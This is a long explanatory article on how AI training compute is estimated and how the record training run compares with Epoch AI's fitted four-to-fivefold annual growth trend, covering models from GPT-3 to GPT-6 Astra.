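# The largest AI training run and the fitted trend in training compute

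## Training compute and two ways of tracking its growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers and investors track it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because outsiders can often estimate it even when a company publishes little about a model. The European Union's AI Act also uses it, with a threshold of 10^25 operations for identifying models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

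Two common ways to describe growth in training compute are to fit a trend to leading models and to track the largest single run, and for a while the results differed widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, tentatively concluded in 2024 that the compute behind leading models had been growing four to five times a year. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1×10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The largest estimate for any model released by the end of 2024 is about 5.0×10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The largest run therefore grew by a factor of about 2.4 in a little over 21 months, whereas growth of four to five times a year would have produced a factor of roughly 12 to 18.

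Neither number is a blunder. One compares two individual training runs, and the other is the slope of a line through a great many.

### Operations, speed and the logarithmic scale

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, so a slower cluster can perform just as large a training run if it works for longer. Papers use "FLOPs" and "flops" sometimes for a total and sometimes for a speed, so readers have to tell from the context which is meant.

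Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. Compute totals also depend on how operations are counted, because chips can multiply and add in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts such an instruction as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do. Counting it as one gives half the total.

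Training runs differ so much in size that an ordinary chart is nearly useless for comparing them. If the vertical axis were tall enough for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, would sit at less than one per cent of its height. Charts of training compute therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step up is a multiplication by ten, an order of magnitude. If compute C starts at C(0) and grows by a constant factor g each year, then after t years

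log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C(0) + t × log₁₀ g

This is the equation of a straight line with slope log₁₀ g. Growth of four times a year is a slope of 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, and five times a year is a slope of 0.70. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives the latter rate in three forms: five times a year, 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and a doubling every 5.2 months.

A lasting change in the growth rate appears as a bend in the line. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) plotted 121 systems from 1952 to 2022 and found a bend around 2010, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off. Before then, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, growing by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 a year. Afterwards it doubled every 4 to 9 months.

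A logarithmic axis also makes large differences look small. The increase in training compute from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra is less than 0.4 orders of magnitude, which is hard to see on a chart that covers seventy years.

### Estimating a single run

Companies sometimes publish the training compute of a model. More often somebody has to work it out, and the preferred way is to count the operations:

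training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments that it processes during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token and makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, because it involves two calculations at each layer, each about as large as the forward one. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each token.

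For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (175×10^9) × (300×10^9) ≈ 3.15×10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that training the model took 3.14×10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. The calculation omits attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10 per cent of the total compute for models of that kind.

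For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula should include only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would wrongly give about 4×10^25 FLOP, close to the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

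The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = seconds of training × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's specification sheet. No real run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, is typically 30 to 50 per cent for large runs, according to *Estimation*, the section of Epoch AI's documentation on these methods. Because analysts usually have to guess utilisation, Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. Chips also run faster on shorter, less precise number formats, so choosing the right peak figure requires knowing which format the developer used.

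When a company discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, the model's training compute can only be inferred from test scores. Epoch AI fits curves that relate benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses them to estimate the undisclosed value. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't be used to check whether compute predicts performance, because they are themselves derived from performance.

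The Epoch AI documentation sorts compute estimates into three grades, with 90 per cent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest interval, because that estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The 2.4-fold rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra is well within that margin. Errors of this size matter a great deal when comparing two models, but less for the slope of a line fitted to dozens of models, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. An error that inflated every estimate by the same factor would leave the slope unchanged.

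### The record series and the fitted trend

The record series gives, for each date, the largest estimated training compute of any model released up to then:

R(t) = the maximum of C over all models released on or before date t

The compute used in the largest training run to date stays level until a model trained with more compute comes out, and then it jumps. It can fall only if someone revises an old estimate. A single model determines the figure at any time, so even a hundred new models just below the record would not change it.

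This definition goes by release dates, so GPT-4, which was trained in 2022, enters the series only in March 2023. It can also include only models that are publicly known and have a numerical compute estimate. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives no figure for several models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the true record may be higher than the known one.

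The fitted trend takes more choices to build. An analyst picks a set of models, plots the logarithm of each one's training compute against its release date, and finds the straight line that lies closest to the points:

log₁₀ C ≈ a + b × (release date in years)

The annual growth factor is 10^b. Here every model in the set pulls on the result, and no model need lie on the line.

The trend can be fitted to different sets of models. Epoch AI's 2024 study defined "notable" models as those with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or significant use. It defined "frontier" models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, which Epoch AI has since narrowed to the top five. Under either frontier rule, a model stays in the sample even after much larger models are released. A model can also qualify without ever having held the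 record for training compute, and such models account for most of the gap between the two measures.

Five invented models are enough to show it. The last column gives the height of the best-fitting line in each year.

| Year | Compute of the new model (FLOP) | Record series (FLOP) | Fitted trend (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10^23 | 1×10^23 | 2.5×10^23 |
| 1 | 1×10^25 | 1×10^25 | 9.8×10^23 |
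| 2 | 1×10^24 | 1×10^25 | 3.8×10^24 |
| 3 | 8×10^24 | 1×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 |
| 4 | 1×10^26 | 1×10^26 | 5.8×10^25 |

The record series rises a hundredfold in year 1, stays level through year 3, then rises tenfold. The fitted trend grows by a factor of about 3.9 every year, so it rises by a factor of 15 between years 1 and 3, while the record is unchanged.

The two measures differ even without the final jump. A line fitted in year 3, before the last model exists, shows compute growing by a factor of about three per year, even though the record has been flat for two years. The year 1 model was far ahead of its time, and the next two models brought the rest of the field closer to it without breaking the record.

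### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and a company's total

People use "compute" to mean at least three different quantities, and a lot of confusion about whether compute is still growing comes from mixing them up.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and other data. The formula with the factor of 6 describes this phase, which for years made up nearly all of training. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

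Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, and training rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute this takes from the number of tokens the model generates. For a model with N parameters and T generated tokens, producing the answers takes about 2NT operations and updating the model takes 6NT. Many developers also run the answers through a fixed reference copy of the model, to keep training from changing the model too much, which adds another 2NT. The total is 8NT or 10NT, so a token of reinforcement learning takes a third or two thirds more compute than a token of pretraining.

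The number of such tokens matters more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that reinforcement learning started from a very low base, so developers could increase it hugely while adding little to total compute. If it accounts for 1 per cent of a run, multiplying it by ten adds only 9 per cent to the whole, which would hardly show on a chart of total training compute.

Whether a published figure includes this later training depends on who compiled it. Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning, which covers distinct phases of training that start from a pretrained model. When Epoch AI counts models, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

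The record series and the fitted trend both cover final training runs, which produce the models people use, rather than all the compute a company uses. Before a final run, developers carry out many smaller ones to find out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and it combines press reports of OpenAI's spending with Epoch AI's own calculation of what the final runs cost, so the 10 per cent share is rough.

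A company's total compute also includes what it uses to run finished models for users, so the total can rise sharply while the largest training run stays the same size. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure doesn't indicate how large any single training run will be.

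## The record run from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, took roughly 3,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3 did six years earlier. The table shows the main records over that period. For GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3, the last column includes the precision label from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
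|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | Developer's own figure |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6×10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | Hardware and training time; low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | Hardware details and benchmark scores; low-precision |
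| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Hardware and training time; high-precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5×10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate; no label |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | Press figure; no label |

The entries for 2021 and 2022 are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, and PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. The table may omit smaller records from those years. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, came out later in 2022. Its training took about 2.6×10^24 FLOP according to the Italian magazine Internazionale, which is close to PaLM's total.

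GPT-3 is a convenient place to start, but it raised the record by a factor of about three at most, and perhaps not at all. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies two DeepMind game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first models above 10^23 FLOP. Long level stretches in the record are therefore not new.

Epoch AI's list covers releases only up to mid-2025 and doesn't include Grok 4, so the last two rows of the table are based on scattered statements. By contrast, the search behind the list included company releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

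The labels "high-precision" and "low-precision" also need some caution. "Low-precision" may correspond to the middle of Epoch AI's three grades, which allows a factor of 10 either way. If so, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute could be anywhere from 5×10^24 to 5×10^26 FLOP, which is from well below GPT-4's to slightly above Grok 3's.

### Growth from one record to the next

If the record rises from C₁ to C₂ in t years, it grows each year by a factor of

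(C₂ / C₁)^(1/t)

The release dates and estimates above give these rates:

| From | To | Total rise | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 67-fold | 2.8 | 4.5× |
| GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2.4-fold | 0.73 | 3.3× |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Grok 3 | 9.3-fold | 1.2 | 6.4× |
| Grok 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.9- to 2.2-fold | 1.5 | 1.5× to 1.7× |

From GPT-3 to Astra as a whole, the record grew by about 3.6 times a year.

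The rate of 3.3 times a year between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra is misleading because the calculation ends on the day the new record appeared. No model with a larger compute estimate came out in the following fourteen months, which count towards the next pair instead. From GPT-4's release to the day before Grok 3's, a period of 23 months, the record grew by only about 1.6 times a year. Grok 3 had 22 times the compute of GPT-4, and including it raises the rate over the same period to about five times a year.

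Whether the record appears ahead of or behind the trend depends heavily on whether the measurement ends before or after a jump. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP before the end of the year if compute kept growing fourfold annually. No model released in 2024 has an estimate that high. Grok 3, released seven weeks into 2025, used more than four times that much.

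Short intervals also magnify errors in the estimates. If the compute ratio between two runs t years apart is wrong by a factor e, the yearly growth rate is wrong by a factor e^(1/t). A factor-of-2.2 error in the ratio of GPT-4 to GPT-3 would change the yearly rate by a factor of 1.3, because nearly three years separate the two models. The same error in the ratio of Gemini 1.0 Ultra to GPT-4 would change it by a factor of 2.9. Growth from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra could then be anywhere from about 1x (no growth) to nearly 10x per year.

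### Training dates and release dates

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. For those seven months the largest run in the record series was still PaLM-sized, although GPT-4 had already used about eight times as much compute.

Dating GPT-4 by the end of its training instead of its release makes the calculated growth before it faster and the growth after it slower. In the figures below, GPT-4's training ends in mid-August 2022. The other developers' training dates are less certain, but a model's training must end before its release, which limits each growth rate.

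| From | To | Growth per year by release date | Growth per year by end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 4.5× | at most 6.7× |
| GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3.3× | at least 1.9× |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 | 5.0× | at least 3.4× |

The two "at least" figures are calculated as if Google and xAI each finished training on the day of release. For example, if Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training ended in August 2023, the growth in training compute from GPT-4 was 2.4 times in a year.

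The record has a flat stretch whether runs are dated by release or by training. In a flat stretch, the record rises by less than about a factor of three while the fitted trend rises by much more. By release date, the stretch lasted 23 months, from March 2023 to February 2025. By training date, it was longer, beginning in August 2022 and lasting up to 30 months, minus the time between the end of Grok 3's training and its release. Dating by training also moves the jump before the flat stretch into 2022, four months after PaLM came out.

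Training dates show more accurately when companies could do a run of a given size, but they are much harder to find, so most charts use release dates.

### How analysts estimate an undisclosed run

GPT-4 shows how an estimate from hardware works. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data, analysed by the research company SemiAnalysis, point to about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses the same duration. The peak speed of an A100 is 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in training, so 95 days at full speed would come to

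25,000 × (3.12×10^14) × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 6.4×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10^25 is a third of this, which implies utilisation of about 33 per cent. Utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, the usual range, and a duration of 90 to 100 days give 1.8×10^25 to 3.4×10^25. Utilisation and duration therefore leave less uncertainty than the "low-precision" label might suggest, and the larger doubt is whether the leaked data are right.

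Figures from Inflection AI, an American start-up, allow an indirect check on the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The company reported that Inflection-2 took 1.0×10^25 FLOP and that its successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40 per cent as much compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 would have taken 8.4×10^24 FLOP, less than Inflection-2. Epoch AI instead lists it at 1.0×10^25, assuming that a better model from the same company took at least as much compute as the earlier one. If both that assumption and the 40 per cent figure are right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a little more than the usual estimate, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra's lead over it shrinks from a factor of 2.4 to at most 2.

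Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* bases its Grok 3 figure of 4.64×10^26 FLOP on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on statements from xAI. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would need about four and a half months, which is long but plausible for a training run.

Epoch AI estimates the compute of some models from what they cost to train. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, and lists the model at 3.4×10^25, near the middle on a logarithmic scale. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's prices.

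When even a cost is missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. The tests include MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI fits a separate S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating scores to compute for each test, then takes the median of the estimates from all the tests.

A company with better algorithms can reach the same score with less compute, so comparing its model with inefficient ones would overestimate the model's training compute. Epoch AI therefore fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

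To test the method, it left out models of known compute one at a time and estimated them from the rest.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

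The method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a model of GPT-3's scale from one of GPT-4's, but not to rank models that all lie between 2×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP.

The test also says little about larger runs, because none of the models in it took more than 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Any higher estimate from scores extends the curve beyond the models that shaped it. The shape of the curve makes matters worse. In its simplest form, a sigmoid relates the score s, between 0 and 1, to x, the logarithm of compute:

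s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is and x₀ is the point at which the score reaches one half. Solving for x gives

x = x₀ + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

A small change in the score then changes x by 1/(k × s × (1 − s)) times as much. This multiplier is 4/k at a score of 50 per cent and about 21/k at 95 per cent, so an error of one percentage point shifts the compute estimate about five times as far at 95 per cent as at 50 per cent.

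Epoch AI doesn't use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute working through a problem before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. It also didn't use imputation for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and progress in algorithms would have made its compute look larger than it was. As companies turned to reasoning models, analysts could no longer fall back on imputation for the models most likely to set a new record.

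### Whether Gemini 1.0 Ultra breaks the flat stretch

Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines imputation with an estimate from known hardware details. Imputation is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the figure is too high by that factor, the model took about 2.3×10^25 FLOP, practically the same as GPT-4, and the record hardly moved in 2023. If it is too low by that factor, the model took 1.1×10^26 FLOP, more than five times as much as GPT-4. The record would then have risen too much to call the whole period from March 2023 flat, although it would still have stayed level from December 2023 until Grok 3.

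Models with better-documented compute make the lower figures more likely, but not certain. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok-2, released the next month, took 3.0×10^25. Both estimates are labelled "high-precision". Without Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the 2024 models would have raised the record only to about 3.8×10^25, or 1.8 times GPT-4's compute. So the flat stretch doesn't depend on the exact compute of Google's model, unless it was more than about 25 per cent above Epoch AI's estimate, which would make it more than three times GPT-4's.

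Twenty-five per cent is a small margin for a low-precision estimate. But the record estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because it is the highest of many. Suppose ten companies train models of the same size and an analyst estimates each one with random error. The highest estimate will almost certainly be too high, and the record will appear to rise even though the models haven't grown. This kind of error may explain part of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's lead, since it is the highest of a cluster of estimates for 2023 and 2024 that includes GPT-4o at 3.8×10^25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6×10^25 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus at 3.6×10^25.

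In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had no compute estimates for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro but thought both were likely to be among the largest models yet. Epoch AI later imputed 1.6×10^25 FLOP each for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, which puts both below GPT-4. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, neither of these obvious candidates for a hidden record in early 2024 set one.

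The evidence favours a real flat stretch, then, with or without a new record in December 2023.

### The conflicting figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, ten days after Grok 3. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4, with the "low-precision" label. The list's entry for Claude Opus 4 implies a larger figure for GPT-4.5. It gives Opus 4 a speculative 1.5×10^26 FLOP and suggests that Opus 4's scale could be comparable to that of "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Grok 3 took seven times the compute listed for GPT-4.5, so the two would not be close in scale if the listed figure were right.

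The lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25, is above every model in the accuracy test, in the range where imputation is weakest. It is still possible, since Epoch AI's range for Opus 4, 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, includes it. But Epoch AI has also treated GPT-4.5 as belonging to a larger class.

The disagreement doesn't affect the record series, because GPT-4.5 would have needed more than 4.6×10^26 FLOP to beat Grok 3 and both figures are far lower. It matters more for OpenAI's own history. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 took only 6.4×10^25 FLOP, GPT-5's final run used less than about three times as much compute as GPT-4's, even though it came two and a half years later. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI likely used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, but the record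 doesn't count experiments.

The article's forecast that the model after GPT-5 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 appears to have come true by a wide margin. Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP, about 15 times the lower figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's largest training run grew about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra.

### From Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that it hasn't disclosed the parameter count either. The figure in circulation comes from the press, where Internazionale puts the total at nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times the 1.8×10^19 it gives for GPT-1. Fifty million times 1.8×10^19 is 9×10^26, so Internazionale's total is between 9×10^26 and 10^27.

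Internazionale calls its numbers estimates. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, attributes the same numbers for GPT-1 and Astra to a New York Times feature of 15 October 2026 and adds that they are based on Epoch AI's estimates. This attribution is credible because Internazionale's figure for GPT-4, 2.1×10^25, is Epoch AI's, but it is still second-hand, and the numbers come with no error range. In late September 2026, Epoch AI's own summary still named Grok 4 as the largest known run, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP.

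The hardware allows a rough check. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for training), as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave a similar number and identified the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of training at 90 to 120 days, without a source. Each of these GPUs has a peak 16-bit speed of about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s. With 105 days and a utilisation of 40 per cent, the sum is

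100,000 × (2.5×10^15) × 0.4 × 105 × 86,400 ≈ 9.1×10^26 FLOP

This estimate is very close to the press figure, but that figure may well have been calculated the same way, in which case the match would only confirm the arithmetic. Changing the assumed training time and utilisation gives a wide range, from 5.8×10^26 for 90 days at 30 per cent to 1.3×10^27 for 120 days at 50 per cent. If OpenAI trained in an 8-bit format, in which the same chips run about twice as fast, the upper end would be 2.6×10^27.

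Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. He apparently meant H100s, the standard chip at the time. A Grace Blackwell GPU is about two and a half times as fast, so 100,000 of them match about 250,000 H100s, which is consistent with his estimate.

The timing is also plausible. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at its Abilene site in Texas, according to *GPT-6*, a web page that collects such statements. The page identifies the model as probably GPT-6. Artificial Analysis gives Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information in its training data, as April 2026. A run that had begun by 12 March, included material from April and lasted no more than 120 days would have ended between April and early July. Astra would then have been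 released two to five months after training ended, compared with seven months for GPT-4.

If the figure of nearly 10^27 is right, the record has gone through a second flat stretch. It rose by less than 10% between Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025, a difference far too small to measure, and then did not change for almost fourteen months, until Astra roughly doubled it. The record rose by a factor of about two in a year and a half, whereas growth of four to five times a year would have raised it by a factor of 8 to 12.

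Growth over this stretch is less certain than over the one before it, because it depends on two uncertain estimates at the ends and very little in between. At the top of the 8-bit range, Astra would have used 5.6 times the compute of Grok 3, so compute would have grown about threefold a year rather than staying flat. An error in the Grok 3 estimate could instead lower the growth rate. If "high-precision" means within a factor of three, Grok 3 may have taken as much as 1.4×10^27 FLOP, and Astra may not have set a record.

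Unknown models are the bigger problem, because the known record has been nearly flat but the actual record may not have been. For 2023 and 2024, a dozen or more estimates from different companies all lie below or close to the record. Epoch AI's systematic list stops after mid-2025, and imputation can't fill the gap for reasoning models. If Google or Anthropic trained a model on 10^27 FLOP in late 2025, the public estimates would not show it. Infobae reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat Astra on several technical tests, but no estimate of its training compute seems to be public.

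Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the running maximum of training compute in Epoch AI's database from 2010 to August 2026, just before Astra came out. Poleg concludes that compute "continues to grow exponentially", which is fair for the period as a whole. However, Epoch AI's published figures show almost no growth in the last eighteen months, and Poleg warns that recent values may still be revised.

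Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a report of 17 November 2026 on tests of two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but no public compute estimate has surfaced for either. Epoch AI doesn't count further-trained versions of a model separately, so GPT-6.2 Astra would be a new entry only if OpenAI trained it from scratch. Huang has also spoken of a run on 400,000 GPUs, without giving a start date. If that run used the same kind of chip as GPT-6 Astra's and lasted as long, it would take nearly 4×10^27 FLOP.

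## How the figure of four to five times a year is obtained

The figure of four to five times a year comes from a study that Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán published at Epoch AI in May 2024. They fitted lines to several overlapping groups of models and got growth rates from a little over three times a year to more than nine. They summarised these results as "four to five", using some judgement about which groups matter most. Earlier researchers, working with fewer models, had disagreed even more widely.

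### Estimates from 2018 to 2023

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated a much faster rate. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much.

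The trend broke down almost as soon as OpenAI published it. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov added more recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest run had less than doubled in nearly three years. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, it would have taken roughly 600 times as much.

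OpenAI's trend line was steep because it ended close to an exceptionally large training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the 2022 paper from the group that became Epoch AI, covered more models and four more years. In its data, the doubling time was 3.7 months for roughly the years that OpenAI had covered, which is close to OpenAI's figure. For 2012 to early 2022 it was 5.7 months, which means training compute grew a little over four times a year.

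That paper also treated the largest models as a separate group, whose compute grew by only 2.3 times a year between 2016 and 2022 (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 3.0). Lohn (2023) looked at models in Epoch AI's data that were within 10 per cent of the previous record, and also found that growth had slowed after about 2017. Before the 2024 study there was already decent evidence that growth in the largest models' compute had slowed, even though compute across the whole field was still growing about fourfold a year.

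### How the study fits a line

Sevilla and Roldán had 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. They used log-linear regression, in which the closest line is the one with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With tᵢ for the release date of model i and yᵢ for the logarithm of its training compute, the slope is

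b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. A model from the middle of the period has tᵢ − t̄ close to zero, so it barely affects the slope however large it is. A model near either end pulls much harder.

To find how far the slope depends on the particular models in the sample, the study used bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the original models, so that some appear twice or more and others drop out, and fits the line again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 90 per cent of the slopes make up the 90 per cent interval. The interval doesn't allow for models missing from the database, or for a mistake that affects all the recent estimates in the same direction. (The study also labels a few intervals 90 per cent in one place and 80 per cent in another, so their exact widths shouldn't carry much weight.)

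The uncertainty of a slope is roughly

σ / (√n × s)

where σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, n is the number of models, and s is the spread of their release dates. For notable models σ is enormous. Judging by the study's cross-validation error, a typical notable model lies above or below the line by a factor of about 60, because the group includes small academic systems as well as the giants. Only a long period with many models can give a precise slope.

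All the data from 2010 to May 2024 gave growth of 4.1 times a year, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The models released since the previous update, in February 2022, gave 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. The second interval is consistent with an unchanged trend, but also with growth of 1.6 times a year, the rate at which the record rose between GPT-4's release and the day before Grok 3's. A slowdown would have been hard to detect from the newer models alone, so they are weak evidence that the trend has held. The precision of the headline figure comes mostly from the years before GPT-4.

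### Growth rates for each group of models

The main results were as follows.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Frontier models (ten largest at release) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
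| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1 |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1 |

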